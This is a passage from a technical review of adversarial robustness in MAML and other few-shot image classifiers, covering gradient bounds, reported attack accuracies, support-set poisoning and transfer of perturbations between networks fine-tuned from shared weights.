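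The choice of tasks can also make the features change, even when MAML itself is unchanged. In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) built regression tasks from randomly drawn networks whose feature layers varied much more from task to task than their heads. A learner that kept its features fixed would do badly on such tasks. They measured feature change as 1 minus the CCA similarity, which was about 0.10 for MAML on miniImageNet. On their tasks it was above 0.12 in all of the more than sixteen variants and averaged 0.36 in one of them.

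Ordinary MAML reuses features on ordinary image benchmarks, but other tasks or a different inner loop can lead to different behaviour. BOIL shows that changing the features can improve accuracy, but not that ordinary MAML changes them. It also doesn't show what happens to a fragile feature when the extractor changes. The new features might be more or less stable, since the support loss is computed only on clean images and doesn't favour stable features.

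### What a small step does to the input gradient

An attacker who uses FGSM or PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. If fine-tuning hardly changes this gradient, it hardly changes how the model responds to a small attack. A Taylor expansion around the starting weights gives

$$\nabla_x L(\theta', x, y) \approx \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_\theta \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\,(\theta' - \theta).$$

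The matrix $\nabla_\theta \nabla_x L$ is the mixed second derivative, which describes how fast the input gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose this matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most M, anywhere on the line from θ to θ'. Suppose also that fine-tuning takes K steps with learning rate α, and that the loss gradient with respect to the weights never has a length above G. Then

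$$\|\nabla_x L(\theta', x, y) - \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\| \le M\,\|\theta' - \theta\| \le M K \alpha G.$$

With ten steps at α = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.1MG. If this equals 1 and the input gradient has length 10 at the starting weights, its length after fine-tuning is at least 9, so most of the sensitivity survives.

The same bound gives weaker support for inherited robustness. If training has reduced the input gradient to length 0.5, a change of length 1 could triple it. The same change is proportionally larger for a network that starts out robust, so robustness may be easier to lose than weakness.

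The length of the gradient is also only a rough guide to the damage. When an attacker can change every pixel value by ε, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A gradient change of length 1, spread evenly over the 21,168 values of a miniImageNet picture, can add about 145 to that sum. A change therefore counts as small only if it is small compared with the gradient that was already there.

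The argument gets weaker as fine-tuning moves the weights further. BOIL takes a single inner step, but with a learning rate of 0.5, fifty times the rate used in the original miniImageNet experiments. An owner with a full dataset may take thousands of steps, and the bound grows with each one. But more steps don't necessarily change the features more. On their synthetic tasks, Miranda and colleagues found that the features changed about as much after one inner step as after 32.

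The bound can also fail for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. When a unit switches on or off, the input gradient can jump, and no finite M can bound its rate of change at a jump. With many units, the jumps may be small enough for the gradient to change gradually, but the bound no longer guarantees this.

The most important exception is the head. Before fine-tuning, the outputs of a MAML network don't yet stand for the classes of the new task, so the loss at θ compares each picture with an arbitrary label. It is more informative to treat the features and the head separately. Write z(x) for the features, J for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the picture, and w for the head weights of one class. The score of that class is w·z(x), and its input gradient is $J^\top w$. Fine-tuning changes J to J' and w to w', so the input gradient changes by

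$$J'^\top w' - J^\top w = (J' - J)^\top w' + J^\top (w' - w).$$

Feature reuse keeps J' − J small, but it doesn't limit w' − w, which can be large after fine-tuning and has no particular limit if the owner attaches a new head. The models share J, which determines how far each feature moves when the picture changes, but each owner's head determines how those movements add up.

The shared J still restricts what an attack can look like. The original miniImageNet network turns each picture, which has 21,168 input values, into 800 features. If the extractor is frozen, the input gradient for any head is a combination of the same 800 patterns. If all the patterns are small, a head needs large weights to produce a large gradient. If some are large, many heads will be easy to attack, though perhaps in different directions.

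### Two heads on the same features

A linear example shows how this can happen. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A picture has three values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the frozen feature extractor computes two features:

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = 5(x_2 + x_3).$$

Head A weighs the features (1, 0.2) and head B weighs them (1, −0.2). Multiplying out gives the scores

$$s_A = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \qquad s_B = x_1 - x_2 - x_3.$$

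The input weights are (1, 1, 1) for A and (1, −1, −1) for B. An attacker who can change each value by ε can shift either score by 3ε. Suppose each model classifies a picture correctly when its score is positive, so the attacker wants to lower both scores.

| Perturbation | Change in A's score | Change in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for A: (−ε, −ε, −ε) | −3ε | +ε |
| Worst for B: (−ε, +ε, +ε) | +ε | −3ε |

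Both models are equally easy to attack, and two thirds of the shift comes from the fragile feature z₂, which both inherited from the starting weights. But the perturbation that harms A most doesn't transfer to B, and instead makes B more confident in the right answer. Real models fine-tuned from the same weights may behave differently, and only attacking such models can show whether they do.

If the second feature is replaced with 0.5(x₂ + x₃) and both heads stay the same, the input weights become (1, 0.1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1, −0.1), and the worst shift falls to 1.2ε for both models. The perturbation that is worst for A now lowers B's score by 0.8ε, two thirds of the most that any attack could achieve. The more stable features make both models less sensitive, but they also make the attack transfer, because both models now rely mainly on x₁.

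### How the head can amplify or suppress a weak feature

The same example shows why fragile features don't always produce a fragile model. With the original z₂, a head with weights (1, 0) doesn't use the fragile feature, so an attacker can shift its score by only ε. A head with weights (1, 1) allows a shift of 11ε. A model can also remain sensitive when it uses the more stable feature. A head with weights (1, 2) on x₁ and 0.5(x₂ + x₃) computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which is the same as model A and equally sensitive.

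Short fine-tuning makes this kind of recovery harder. The gradient of a score with respect to a head weight is the feature's value, so for the same error, a feature ten times smaller gets a head update ten times smaller. That update then multiplies the smaller feature. If the head starts with zero weight on the second feature, one step puts a hundred times less weight on x₂ and x₃ with the factor 0.5 than with the factor 5. With enough steps, the head could make up the difference. The starting weights therefore affect which features a briefly fine-tuned model relies on, as well as which are available.

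Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a more general version of the link between features and head. They consider a linear head on a fixed feature extractor. For the usual classification loss, the average rise in loss under attack satisfies

$$\text{rise in loss} \le 2 \,\max_i \|w_i\| \times \text{average worst feature shift}.$$

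Here wᵢ is the list of head weights for class i, and the feature shift is how far an attack can move a picture's features. If the features hardly move and the head weights aren't large, the loss can't rise much on any new task.

This is an upper bound, so it supports inherited robustness much better than inherited weakness. A large feature shift allows a large rise in loss but need not cause one. The bound can also be very loose. In one experiment, Nern and colleagues took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a new head for it on CIFAR-10. The average feature shift was 0.98 and the longest weight vector in the head had length 4.4, so the bound allowed a rise of about 8.6. The actual rise was 0.74.

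When they penalised large head weights, the length fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss fell to 0.46, with the same feature extractor. This looks like an easy way to make a model more resistant, but a smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong answers. Their second theorem gives a condition under which no attack within the budget can change the predicted class y:

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\| \le \min_{j \ne y} \frac{s_y - s_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|}.$$

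The scores $s_y$ and $s_j$ belong to the predicted class and a rival class. Halving every head weight halves both the gap between the scores and the distance between the two classes' weights, so the condition stays exactly as hard to meet. A smaller head can therefore make the model less confident, and so lower its loss under attack, without protecting any prediction. Changing the relative weights of the features, however, can help.

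*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) studies whether a fine-tuned model inherits weakness from pre-training, using a simplified mathematical setting where each input mixes a few hidden features. Fine-tuning keeps the pre-trained layer fixed and finds the best head for clean data. The paper proves that some pre-trained layers with the lowest possible clean loss still produce a model that is highly vulnerable to attack. If adversarial pre-training instead makes each unit respond to a single hidden feature, the fine-tuned model is robust, even though fine-tuning used only clean data.

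The result about weakness shows that such layers exist, but not that ordinary training usually finds them. The pre-training in the model is also ordinary supervised or contrastive training, without MAML's inner loop. Still, the result shows that the weakness can remain even with a perfect clean score or the best possible clean head.

### Sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs

The sensitivity that *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* describes concerns the weights, not the picture, but the first layer links the two. Suppose this layer multiplies the picture x by a weight matrix W, and let u be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the product Wx. The chain rule gives a gradient of $u x^\top$ with respect to W and $W^\top u$ with respect to x. Comparing their lengths gives

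$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses this relation to explain why training that settles where the loss is flat in the weights tends to produce functions that are smooth in the input. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) extends it to networks with several outputs.

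The inequality guarantees a small input gradient when the weight gradient is small, provided that W isn't too large and x isn't too small. A large weight gradient only removes that guarantee, so if MAML did increase the sensitivity to first-layer weights, the network could be fragile but wouldn't have to be. The guarantee is also weaker for the convolutional networks in most MAML experiments. They apply the same filter across the whole image, so contributions from different places can cancel in the weight gradient while the input gradient stays large.

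Sensitivity to weights can change even when the function doesn't. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output unchanged, so the model is exactly as easy to attack as before. But the gradient with respect to the first layer halves, and the gradient with respect to the next layer doubles. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) removes all such rescalings before measuring flatness, then proves that flatness limits the average input sensitivity on the training data, which is again a guarantee in one direction.

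Measurements by Chijiwa and colleagues also suggest that MAML doesn't make the loss sensitive to all the weights. During training, the inner-loop gradients in the feature extractor shrink, while the head keeps changing. Large feature values are enough to make the head respond strongly to small changes in its weights, even if an attacker can't easily change those features.

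## How vulnerable are models fine-tuned from ordinary MAML weights?

Few-shot classifiers fine-tuned from ordinary MAML weights do badly against two kinds of attack. An attacker can alter some of the support pictures before fine-tuning, so that the model learns the wrong thing from them, or alter the pictures that the fine-tuned model has to classify.

### Attacks on the test pictures

Goldblum and colleagues fine-tuned models from ordinary MAML weights for 10 steps on clean support images, then attacked the query images with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

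| Task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 45.04% | 0.03% |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 60.25% | 0.03% |
| Omniglot, 1-shot | 91.50% | 68.46% |
| Omniglot, 5-shot | 97.12% | 82.28% |

The test used 150,000 pictures, so 0.03% means the model got about 45 right. This is far worse than guessing, because the attacker knows the right label and pushes the answer away from it. Using five pictures per class instead of one raises clean accuracy on miniImageNet by 15 points but does not raise robust accuracy.

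The Omniglot models appear to resist attack much better, probably because 8/255 is a very small budget for high-contrast drawings. Mądry and colleagues' plain digit classifier collapsed under a budget about ten times as large. The drawings are also small, at 28 by 28 pixels with one brightness value each. By Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum argument, an attack at 8/255 can shift a sum over such a drawing by about 25m, where m is the average size of a weight, compared with 664m for a miniImageNet picture. The 82.28% is therefore not inherited robustness, since the weights were never trained to resist attacks, and a larger budget would very likely lower the score.

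On miniImageNet, Wang and colleagues' 1-shot MAML models had 43.6% clean accuracy and 3.17% robust accuracy, about a hundred times the 0.03% robust accuracy that Goldblum and colleagues measured. But Wang and colleagues used a weaker attack, with a perturbation budget of only 2/255 and 10 steps of PGD instead of 20. Clean accuracy was nearly the same in the two papers, so the weaker attack probably explains most of the gap.

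Wang and colleagues also tested MAML at 8/255 on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot dataset of small photographs. They measured 0.235% robust accuracy on 1-shot tasks and 0.225% on 5-shot tasks, so both papers report almost no robust accuracy at the larger budget.

The result at 2/255 is arguably more worrying, because the model loses about 93% of its accuracy even though the attacker changes each pixel value by less than 1% of the brightness range.

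### Is MAML to blame?

Wang and colleagues compared MAML with ordinary supervised training, which helps to show whether MAML's own training causes the weakness. Supervised weights trained on the whole training set led to 29.74% clean and 3.51% robust accuracy at 2/255, compared with 43.6% and 3.17% for MAML. Since MAML's weights led to much better accuracy on clean pictures but equally poor accuracy under attack, the outer loop seems neither to create the weakness nor to protect against it. However, both robust scores are so close to zero that a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

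A larger network helps only a little. With ResNet18, an 18-layer network, Wang and colleagues measured 43.1% clean and 5.347% robust accuracy for MAML, compared with 3.17% robust accuracy for their usual network of four convolutional layers. Robust accuracy with ResNet18 is still far below what guessing would achieve. The result also comes from a single architecture that is modest by current standards.

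In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of Goldblum and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked what a larger feature extractor would do, and whether the results would hold for attacks that don't limit the change to each pixel value. The paper partly answers the second question, but for a different few-shot method, R2-D2. Ordinary R2-D2 failed against more than one attack. Two iterations of DeepFool, which doesn't keep to the 8/255 limit, left it with 7.91% accuracy on miniImageNet and 0.00% on CIFAR-FS. PGD with 20 random restarts left it with 0.0% and 0.01%, respectively.

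### Methods that leave the features alone

Original MAML fine-tunes every layer, which might make it more fragile than methods that freeze the feature extractor. Goldblum and colleagues tested three such methods, prototypical networks, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet. R2-D2 fits a new head by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. MetaOptNet fits the head with a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. These are the results on 5-shot tasks.

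| Method | Clean, miniImageNet | Clean, CIFAR-FS | Robust, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 70.23% | 79.66% | 0.00% |
| R2-D2 | 73.02% | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| MetaOptNet | 78.12% | 84.11% | 0.00% |

The 1-shot results were also 0.00% throughout. The attack defeats all four methods almost completely, so the results can't be used to rank them, and MAML's 0.03% doesn't show that it is more robust. For MAML, even a budget of 2/255 is too large to allow a ranking.

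The zero robust accuracies of the prototypical networks are more informative about where the weakness is. Fine-tuning a prototypical network trains no weights. It only uses the support pictures to compute an average for each class, and a new picture gets the label of the nearest average. To change the label, an attacker has to move the picture's features across the boundary halfway between two averages. A robust accuracy of 0.00% means that PGD does this for practically every picture the model would have got right. The network has no learned head weights that could amplify a small movement, so the features themselves must be moving too far relative to the distance between the classes. Those features come from the starting weights, which fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

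Raghu and colleagues found that MAML's features hardly change during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model probably inherits the initialisation's sensitivity to adversarial changes. However, they measured the features only on clean images.

MetaOptNet's failure supports the same conclusion. A wide margin in feature space should help, because an attacker has to shift the features further to change the prediction. Goldblum and colleagues take the result as a sign that a more robust way of fitting the head can't protect a model whose features are fragile.

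Wang and colleagues looked at the features more directly by picking a random unit in the last layer before the head and altering an input picture to make that unit respond as strongly as possible. With starting weights trained to resist attack, the alterations traced the outlines and colours of the objects in the picture, whereas with ordinary MAML weights they had no recognisable shape. This fits the idea that ordinary MAML relies on patterns that people can't see and attackers can easily change, but pictures from a single unit are weak evidence for it.

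### Trying to repair the model afterwards

Someone who downloads ordinary MAML weights might try to make the model resistant to attack during fine-tuning. Goldblum and colleagues tested adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model on support images altered by 7 steps of PGD. On 5-shot miniImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, but clean accuracy fell from 60.25% to 32.45%. On 1-shot tasks, robust accuracy reached only 0.20%.

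The ordinary starting weights may be limiting the model's resistance, or 25 pictures may be too few to teach resistance from any starting weights. To distinguish these explanations, we can compare this result with the result of using the same recipe on starting weights that already have some resistance. Goldblum and colleagues trained such weights by attacking the query pictures in the outer loop.

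| Starting weights | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | Clean | 60.25% | 0.03% |
| Ordinary MAML | Adversarial | 32.45% | 1.55% |
| Trained on attacked queries | Clean | 33.45% | 23.07% |
| Trained on attacked queries | Adversarial | 33.03% | 23.29% |

Both explanations are partly right. After adversarial fine-tuning, the two sets of starting weights lead to almost the same clean accuracy but differ by nearly 22 points in robust accuracy, so the starting weights clearly matter. But adversarial fine-tuning itself raised robust accuracy by only 0.22 points for the resistant weights and 1.52 points for the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues found a similarly small gain at their smaller budget, where it raised a resistant model's robust accuracy from 22.9% to 23.5%. If fine-tuning can't supply the resistance, it has to come from the starting weights.

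The 1-shot results would be a poor basis for this argument because, after adversarial fine-tuning, the resistant weights reached 17.87% robust accuracy but only 21.23% clean accuracy, which is barely above guessing.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the models need more pictures or more fine-tuning. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 barely change the feature extractor on clean data, and may be too few to replace fragile features even with thousands of pictures. Mądry and colleagues obtained a resistant network by adversarial training on a full dataset, so ordinary MAML weights could presumably become resistant with enough data and steps, though an owner with that much data would have little need for MAML.

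The repair did work to some extent on Omniglot, raising robust accuracy from 82.28% to 87.94% on 5-shot tasks and from 68.46% to 74.66% on 1-shot tasks, with no loss of clean accuracy. A few attacked examples may be enough to improve a model that already gets most attacked pictures right.

Goldblum and colleagues also tried cleaning the images before classifying them, without changing the model. One defence, DefenseGAN, replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Another removes noise and then sharpens the result. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, DefenseGAN raised the robust accuracy of ordinary R2-D2 from 0.00% to 28.05%, and the other defence raised it to 23.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.81% to 35.15% in both cases. The cleaning networks had trained on every class of CIFAR-100, which is more data than someone using few-shot learning would normally have. Goldblum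 and colleagues also note that newer attacks have badly weakened DefenseGAN, so 28.05% may overstate its robustness.

Adversarial fine-tuning may damage clean accuracy so much because the model's owner is in effect corrupting the support set. If the features are fragile, PGD can alter a picture of a beetle until its features resemble those of a violin. The head then learns to classify violin-like features as a beetle. An attacker could corrupt the support set in the same way on purpose.

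### Attacks on the support set

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, studied an attacker who alters a few support images but not their labels or the test images. The attacker knows the starting weights and the fine-tuning procedure, and can see the whole support set. The number of images the attacker may alter is limited, and each pixel value may move by at most 8/255 on miniImageNet and 0.3 of the brightness range on Omniglot.

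The attacker wants the fine-tuned model to do badly on pictures that nobody has seen yet. Since those aren't available, Xu and colleagues use the original, unaltered support pictures as a stand-in. The attack repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Fine-tune from the starting weights on the support set, including the altered pictures.
2. Measure the loss of the resulting model on the unaltered support pictures.
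3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels of the altered pictures.
4. Move each pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and bring it back within the budget if necessary.

Step 3 requires differentiating through fine-tuning, as MAML's outer loop does. With a single inner step, the support picture $x_i$ affects the loss only through the fine-tuned weights θ', so the chain rule gives

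$$\nabla_{x_i} L(\theta') = -\alpha\, \nabla_\theta \nabla_{x_i} L_S(\theta)\; \nabla L(\theta').$$

The middle matrix is the mixed second derivative from the earlier argument about small fine-tuning steps. Here it describes how the fine-tuned weights change when someone alters a support image.

For the head, this matrix depends on J, the derivatives of the features with respect to the picture, because a picture can influence the head's update only through its features. If a small change to the picture changes the features a lot, it can also change the head a lot. Fragile features in the starting weights should therefore help an attacker who alters the support set as well as one who alters the test pictures.

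The attacker also has to choose which pictures to alter. There are over three million ways to pick 10 out of 25, so Xu and colleagues choose one picture at a time, trying every remaining picture and keeping the most damaging one. They tested the method on 100 5-way 5-shot tasks with a four-layer network. These are the accuracies on clean miniImageNet test pictures.

| Support pictures altered | 1 fine-tuning step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
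|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 of 25 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 of 25 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 of 25 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| 10 of 25 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| None, random starting weights | 23.4% | 23.4% | 27.5% |

With ten altered pictures, the model does worse than one fine-tuned from random weights on clean pictures, so the attack removes the whole benefit of MAML's training. Random noise of the same size on ten pictures lowers the score by only about one point. The unattacked scores are slightly high because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks on which the model had over 55% accuracy before the attack.

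On Omniglot, accuracy after a single fine-tuning step fell from 99.0% to 96.2% when one picture was altered. Altering ten lowered it to 61.4%, still above the 46.6% from random starting weights. That is a fairly mild result for such a large budget.

Xu and colleagues conclude that more fine-tuning makes MAML more robust. On miniImageNet, one altered picture lowers accuracy by about 15 points after one step of fine-tuning and 10 points after ten. But extra steps make little difference on Omniglot, where ten altered pictures lower accuracy by between 36 and 38 points. A longer inner loop also makes the attacker's gradient harder to follow, so the smaller drop after ten steps on miniImageNet may partly reflect a less effective attack.

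### Spoiling one class through another

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to make the model fail on only one class. When they altered all five support pictures of that class, the model recognised only about 10% of the class's test pictures. They could also lower accuracy on the target class by altering pictures of another class, for example altering dogs to make the model worse at recognising cats. This worked best after a single fine-tuning step. With five or ten steps, altering the target class's own pictures was usually more effective.

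MAML and prototypical networks respond differently to the indirect attack. On Omniglot, prototypical networks lost a lot of accuracy when the attacker altered pictures of the target class, but hardly any when the attacker altered another class. This is unsurprising given their design. Altering the dog pictures moves the average for dogs but not the average for cats, so a cat picture is misclassified only if the dog average ends up closer to it. In MAML, every support picture contributes to the same weight update, so an altered dog picture can affect what the model learns about cats.

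Xu and colleagues found that SNAIL was also vulnerable to the indirect attack. SNAIL reads the support examples as a sequence and labels the next picture without changing any weights, so fine-tuning the features can't be the whole explanation. In both MAML and SNAIL, each support picture can affect the answer for every class. ANIL, which fine-tunes only the head, should be exposed in the same way, because changing the dog examples also changes the gradients for the cat weights in a shared head.

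### Poisoning larger support sets

*Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) tested a similar attack on a larger network and a wider range of images. The main target was Simple CNAPs, which uses a ResNet18 feature extractor. A second network takes the support set as input and outputs numbers that scale and shift the features, adapting them to the new task without gradient steps. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets in which a support set can have up to 500 images.

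The attacker altered 20% of the support pictures by up to 5% of the brightness range, or about 13/255. Unlike Xu and colleagues' attacker, this one had a set of labelled query pictures to optimise against. On separate test pictures, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 14.8% on ImageNet tasks and from 78.5% to 7.2% on aircraft. Accuracy on handwritten digits again fell less, from 90.3% to 68.9%. A larger feature extractor and a larger support set evidently don't prevent this kind of attack, although 20% of 500 pictures is a lot for an attacker to control.

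For comparison, Oldewage and colleagues made ordinary adversarial examples against the finished classifier and put them in the support set. This requires much less computation because the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the model's adaptation. The attack lowered accuracy to 42.8% on ImageNet tasks, and from 53.5% to 25.0% on CIFAR-100. Images made to fool the finished classifier therefore also do harm when the model adapts to them, which supports the explanation of why adversarial fine-tuning reduces clean accuracy.

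Oldewage and colleagues mention "similar outcomes" for MAML and prototypical networks but give no figures, so they don't show which is more vulnerable. The altered support sets did less damage to models with a different feature extractor, unless the attacker could alter every picture by a large amount.

When a support set is poisoned, the model's errors come from the poisoned pictures, not from the starting weights, so another owner who fine-tunes from the same weights on clean pictures gets a model that works normally. But the starting weights probably do affect how easily a few bad pictures can mislead a model, so owners who share them may share this vulnerability. According to the abstract of an earlier paper by Oldewage and colleagues, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, one form of adversarial training significantly improved resistance to attacks on both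 the support set and test pictures. One would expect this if both attacks exploit the same fragile features.

An owner could also try to find the altered pictures before fine-tuning, as *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) proposes for two classifiers that compare features.

It is harder to say whether models fine-tuned from MAML weights are easier to mislead than models with other starting weights. Xu and colleagues attacked models fine-tuned from MAML weights, but gave their randomly initialised models only clean support images. A fair test would poison the support sets of models fine-tuned from MAML weights and from ordinary pre-trained weights, using the same budget and number of steps for both.

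## Do models fine-tuned from the same weights fail on the same attacks?

An attacker may have the public starting weights but not the model fine-tuned from them. The attacker then has to alter a picture using the starting network and hope that it fools the fine-tuned one. Fooling the fine-tuned model this way is a stricter test of inheritance than attacking it directly, because two models can inherit the same fragile feature and still need different perturbations, as the linear example with two heads showed.

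No one seems to have published a test of this on MAML weights. The closest evidence comes from networks with ordinary pre-training. Below, the parent is the pre-trained network, and siblings are models that different owners fine-tuned from it.

### Attacking the features instead of the answer

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of a loss, and the usual loss requires a label. A MAML network's outputs don't correspond to a new task's classes until fine-tuning, so an attacker who alters a picture of a violin to raise the loss under the starting weights only pushes the picture away from an arbitrary output.

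The features don't depend on the order of the classes. If z(x) stands for the features that the starting weights compute, the attacker can look for the perturbation that moves them furthest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|.$$

PGD can do this approximately, but it has to start from a random point within the budget rather than from the original picture. The squared distance there is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero.

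Fine-tuning then changes the features from z to z'. By the triangle inequality, the same perturbation moves the fine-tuned model's features by at least

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\| - \|z'(x+\delta) - z(x+\delta)\| - \|z'(x) - z(x)\|.$$

The two subtracted terms measure how far fine-tuning moves the features of the altered picture and those of the original. If the attack moves the features by 10 and fine-tuning moves each picture's features by 1, a shift of at least 8 remains. ANIL fine-tunes only the head, so both terms are zero and the whole shift remains in every fine-tuned model. With MAML, the terms are probably small, at least for clean pictures.

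The shift also has to change the answer. Write Δz for the shift in the victim's features. The victim's score for a rival class j overtakes its score for the predicted class y when

$$(w_j - w_y)\cdot \Delta z > s_y - s_j.$$

An attacker who doesn't know the head can make the feature shift Δz large but can't tell which direction would change the prediction. In a 5-way task, at most four independent directions in feature space affect which class the head predicts, while the original miniImageNet network has 800 features. A shift in a random direction would have, on average, 1/200 of its squared length in those four directions. Real shifts aren't random, and the head probably relies on some of the features that an attack moves most, but only experiments can show how often this is enough to change the prediction.

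An attacker who has labelled pictures of the victim's classes can attack more effectively. *Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) averaged the features of each class, then ran PGD on a picture's distances from these averages instead of on class scores, without using any head. On CIFAR10 at 8/255, this lowered the accuracy of another network of the same design to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for ordinary PGD using the attacker's own head. The same method should work from MAML's starting weights, since it doesn't depend on what the outputs mean.

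The attacked models in this experiment were trained from different random seeds and shared no pre-trained weights, yet the perturbations transferred almost perfectly. They also transferred to two other architectures, where accuracy fell to 26.35% and 23.74%. Training on the same images was evidently enough for the attacks to transfer. A test of whether models inherit weaknesses from a shared initialisation therefore has to compare models that share one with models that don't.

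### Attacks from a parent and from a sibling

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, made this comparison. They used network A to create perturbations and network B as the victim, and trained the pair in three ways:

- *Scratch*: A and B start from separate random weights and train on different datasets.
- *Fine-tune*: B starts from the finished weights of A, which makes A its parent.
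- *CommonInit*: A and B both start from a third network, C, which makes them siblings.

Four of the datasets contain digits, either handwritten or on coloured backgrounds, and three contain small photographs. A and B always had the same classes, so the attacker could use ordinary FGSM on A with the true labels. Some victims had very little training data. In one task, B learned from 74 handwritten digits in the USPS dataset, about seven per class, which is close to few-shot learning.

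In that task, A had trained on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, and C on SVHN, a set of digits on coloured backgrounds. The largest budget was 0.125, for images with values between −1 and 1. If the budget is on the same scale, it is about 16/255. The victim's accuracy stayed above 80% with perturbations from an unrelated network, but was 70.59% with those from a sibling and 17.53% with those from the parent.

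The parent's perturbations therefore did far more damage than the sibling's. Arakelyan and colleagues likewise found that attacks from siblings did much less harm when the victim's owner had fine-tuned all the weights. However, the siblings in both experiments had been fine-tuned at length on whole datasets. Two MAML siblings are only a few gradient steps apart, so their features should be much more alike.

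Sharing a starting point didn't always help the attacker. In one task, A and B both started from a network trained on MNIST, then A trained on SVHN and B on synthetic coloured digits. By the paper's measure, perturbations transferred less well between these two networks than between unrelated ones. Zhang, Song and colleagues suggest that handwritten digits are too different from the coloured ones. Fine-tuning may have had to replace most of the shared features.

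Similarity between the datasets also affected attacks from the parent. When the victim was fine-tuned on 600 MNIST digits, perturbations from a parent trained on 5,000 USPS digits transferred better than those from a parent trained on 5,000 SVHN digits. MAML's training and test tasks usually come from the same dataset, which should make transfer easier.

The paper's measure of transfer needs some care. It is

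$$\gamma = \frac{a_b - a_w}{a_w},$$

where $a_b$ is the victim's accuracy under the transferred attack and $a_w$ its accuracy when the attacker uses the victim's own gradient. A lower γ is supposed to mean better transfer. But γ also falls when the victim resists direct attack better. If $a_b$ is 80% for two models and $a_w$ is 50% for one and 80% for the other, γ is 0.6 for the first and 0 for the second, although the transferred attack did equally well against both. The drop from over 80% to 17.53% is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this ratio.

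### Why fine-tuning can seem to help and harm

The same experiments found that fine-tuning made models more robust when the attacker had full access to them and used their own gradients, even though it made them easier to attack with their parent's gradients. For a network trained on 600 MNIST digits, accuracy under FGSM with full access was 50.86% after training from scratch and 84.96% after fine-tuning from an SVHN network.

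Both can be true because the two attacks depend on different properties of the gradient. Let g be the victim's input gradient and a the parent's. For small perturbations, FGSM raises the victim's loss by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| \;\text{ with its own gradient}, \qquad \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(a_i)\, g_i \;\text{ with the parent's}.$$

The size of the victim's gradient limits both attacks, but the transferred attack also depends on how often that gradient has the same sign as the other network's. In an invented example where each picture has 1,000 input values, the model trained from scratch has gradient entries of size 0.02, and their signs match the other network's at 55% of the values. The fine-tuned model has entries of size 0.01, and their signs match at 90%.

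| Victim | Rise in loss, own gradient | Rise in loss, other network's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 20ε | 2ε |
| Fine-tuned | 10ε | 8ε |

Fine-tuning halves the damage from the direct attack and quadruples the damage from the transferred one. Zhang, Song and colleagues found that gradients were usually smaller in the fine-tuned model, which fits the drop in damage from the direct attack. Shared features would explain why the gradients' signs match more often.

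The improvement in robustness may be partly an illusion, because these experiments used only FGSM, which can overstate robustness. On the USPS task, γ was below zero at the largest budget, so the parent's perturbations did more damage than those made from the victim's own gradient. This is impossible under the linear approximation, where the most damaging perturbation within the budget follows the signs of the victim's own gradient. An attacker with full access to the victim could reuse the adversarial images made from the parent, so the victim's true robust accuracy at that budget was at most 17.53%.

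The result also conflicts with the ImageNet comparison by Zhang, Sang and colleagues, in which fine-tuned networks were much less robust under PGD than networks trained from scratch. The weaker attack could explain the difference, and so could the amount of data. The 2020 experiments trained the victim on between 74 and about 4,800 pictures, and a network trained from scratch on so few may be a poor baseline. With 50 MNIST digits, the model trained from scratch had 91.59% clean accuracy and 71.45% under attack, compared with about 96.6% and 85.5% for the fine-tuned one. As the number of digits grew, the model trained from scratch improved while the fine-tuned one stayed about the same.

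### Attacks that need only the public network

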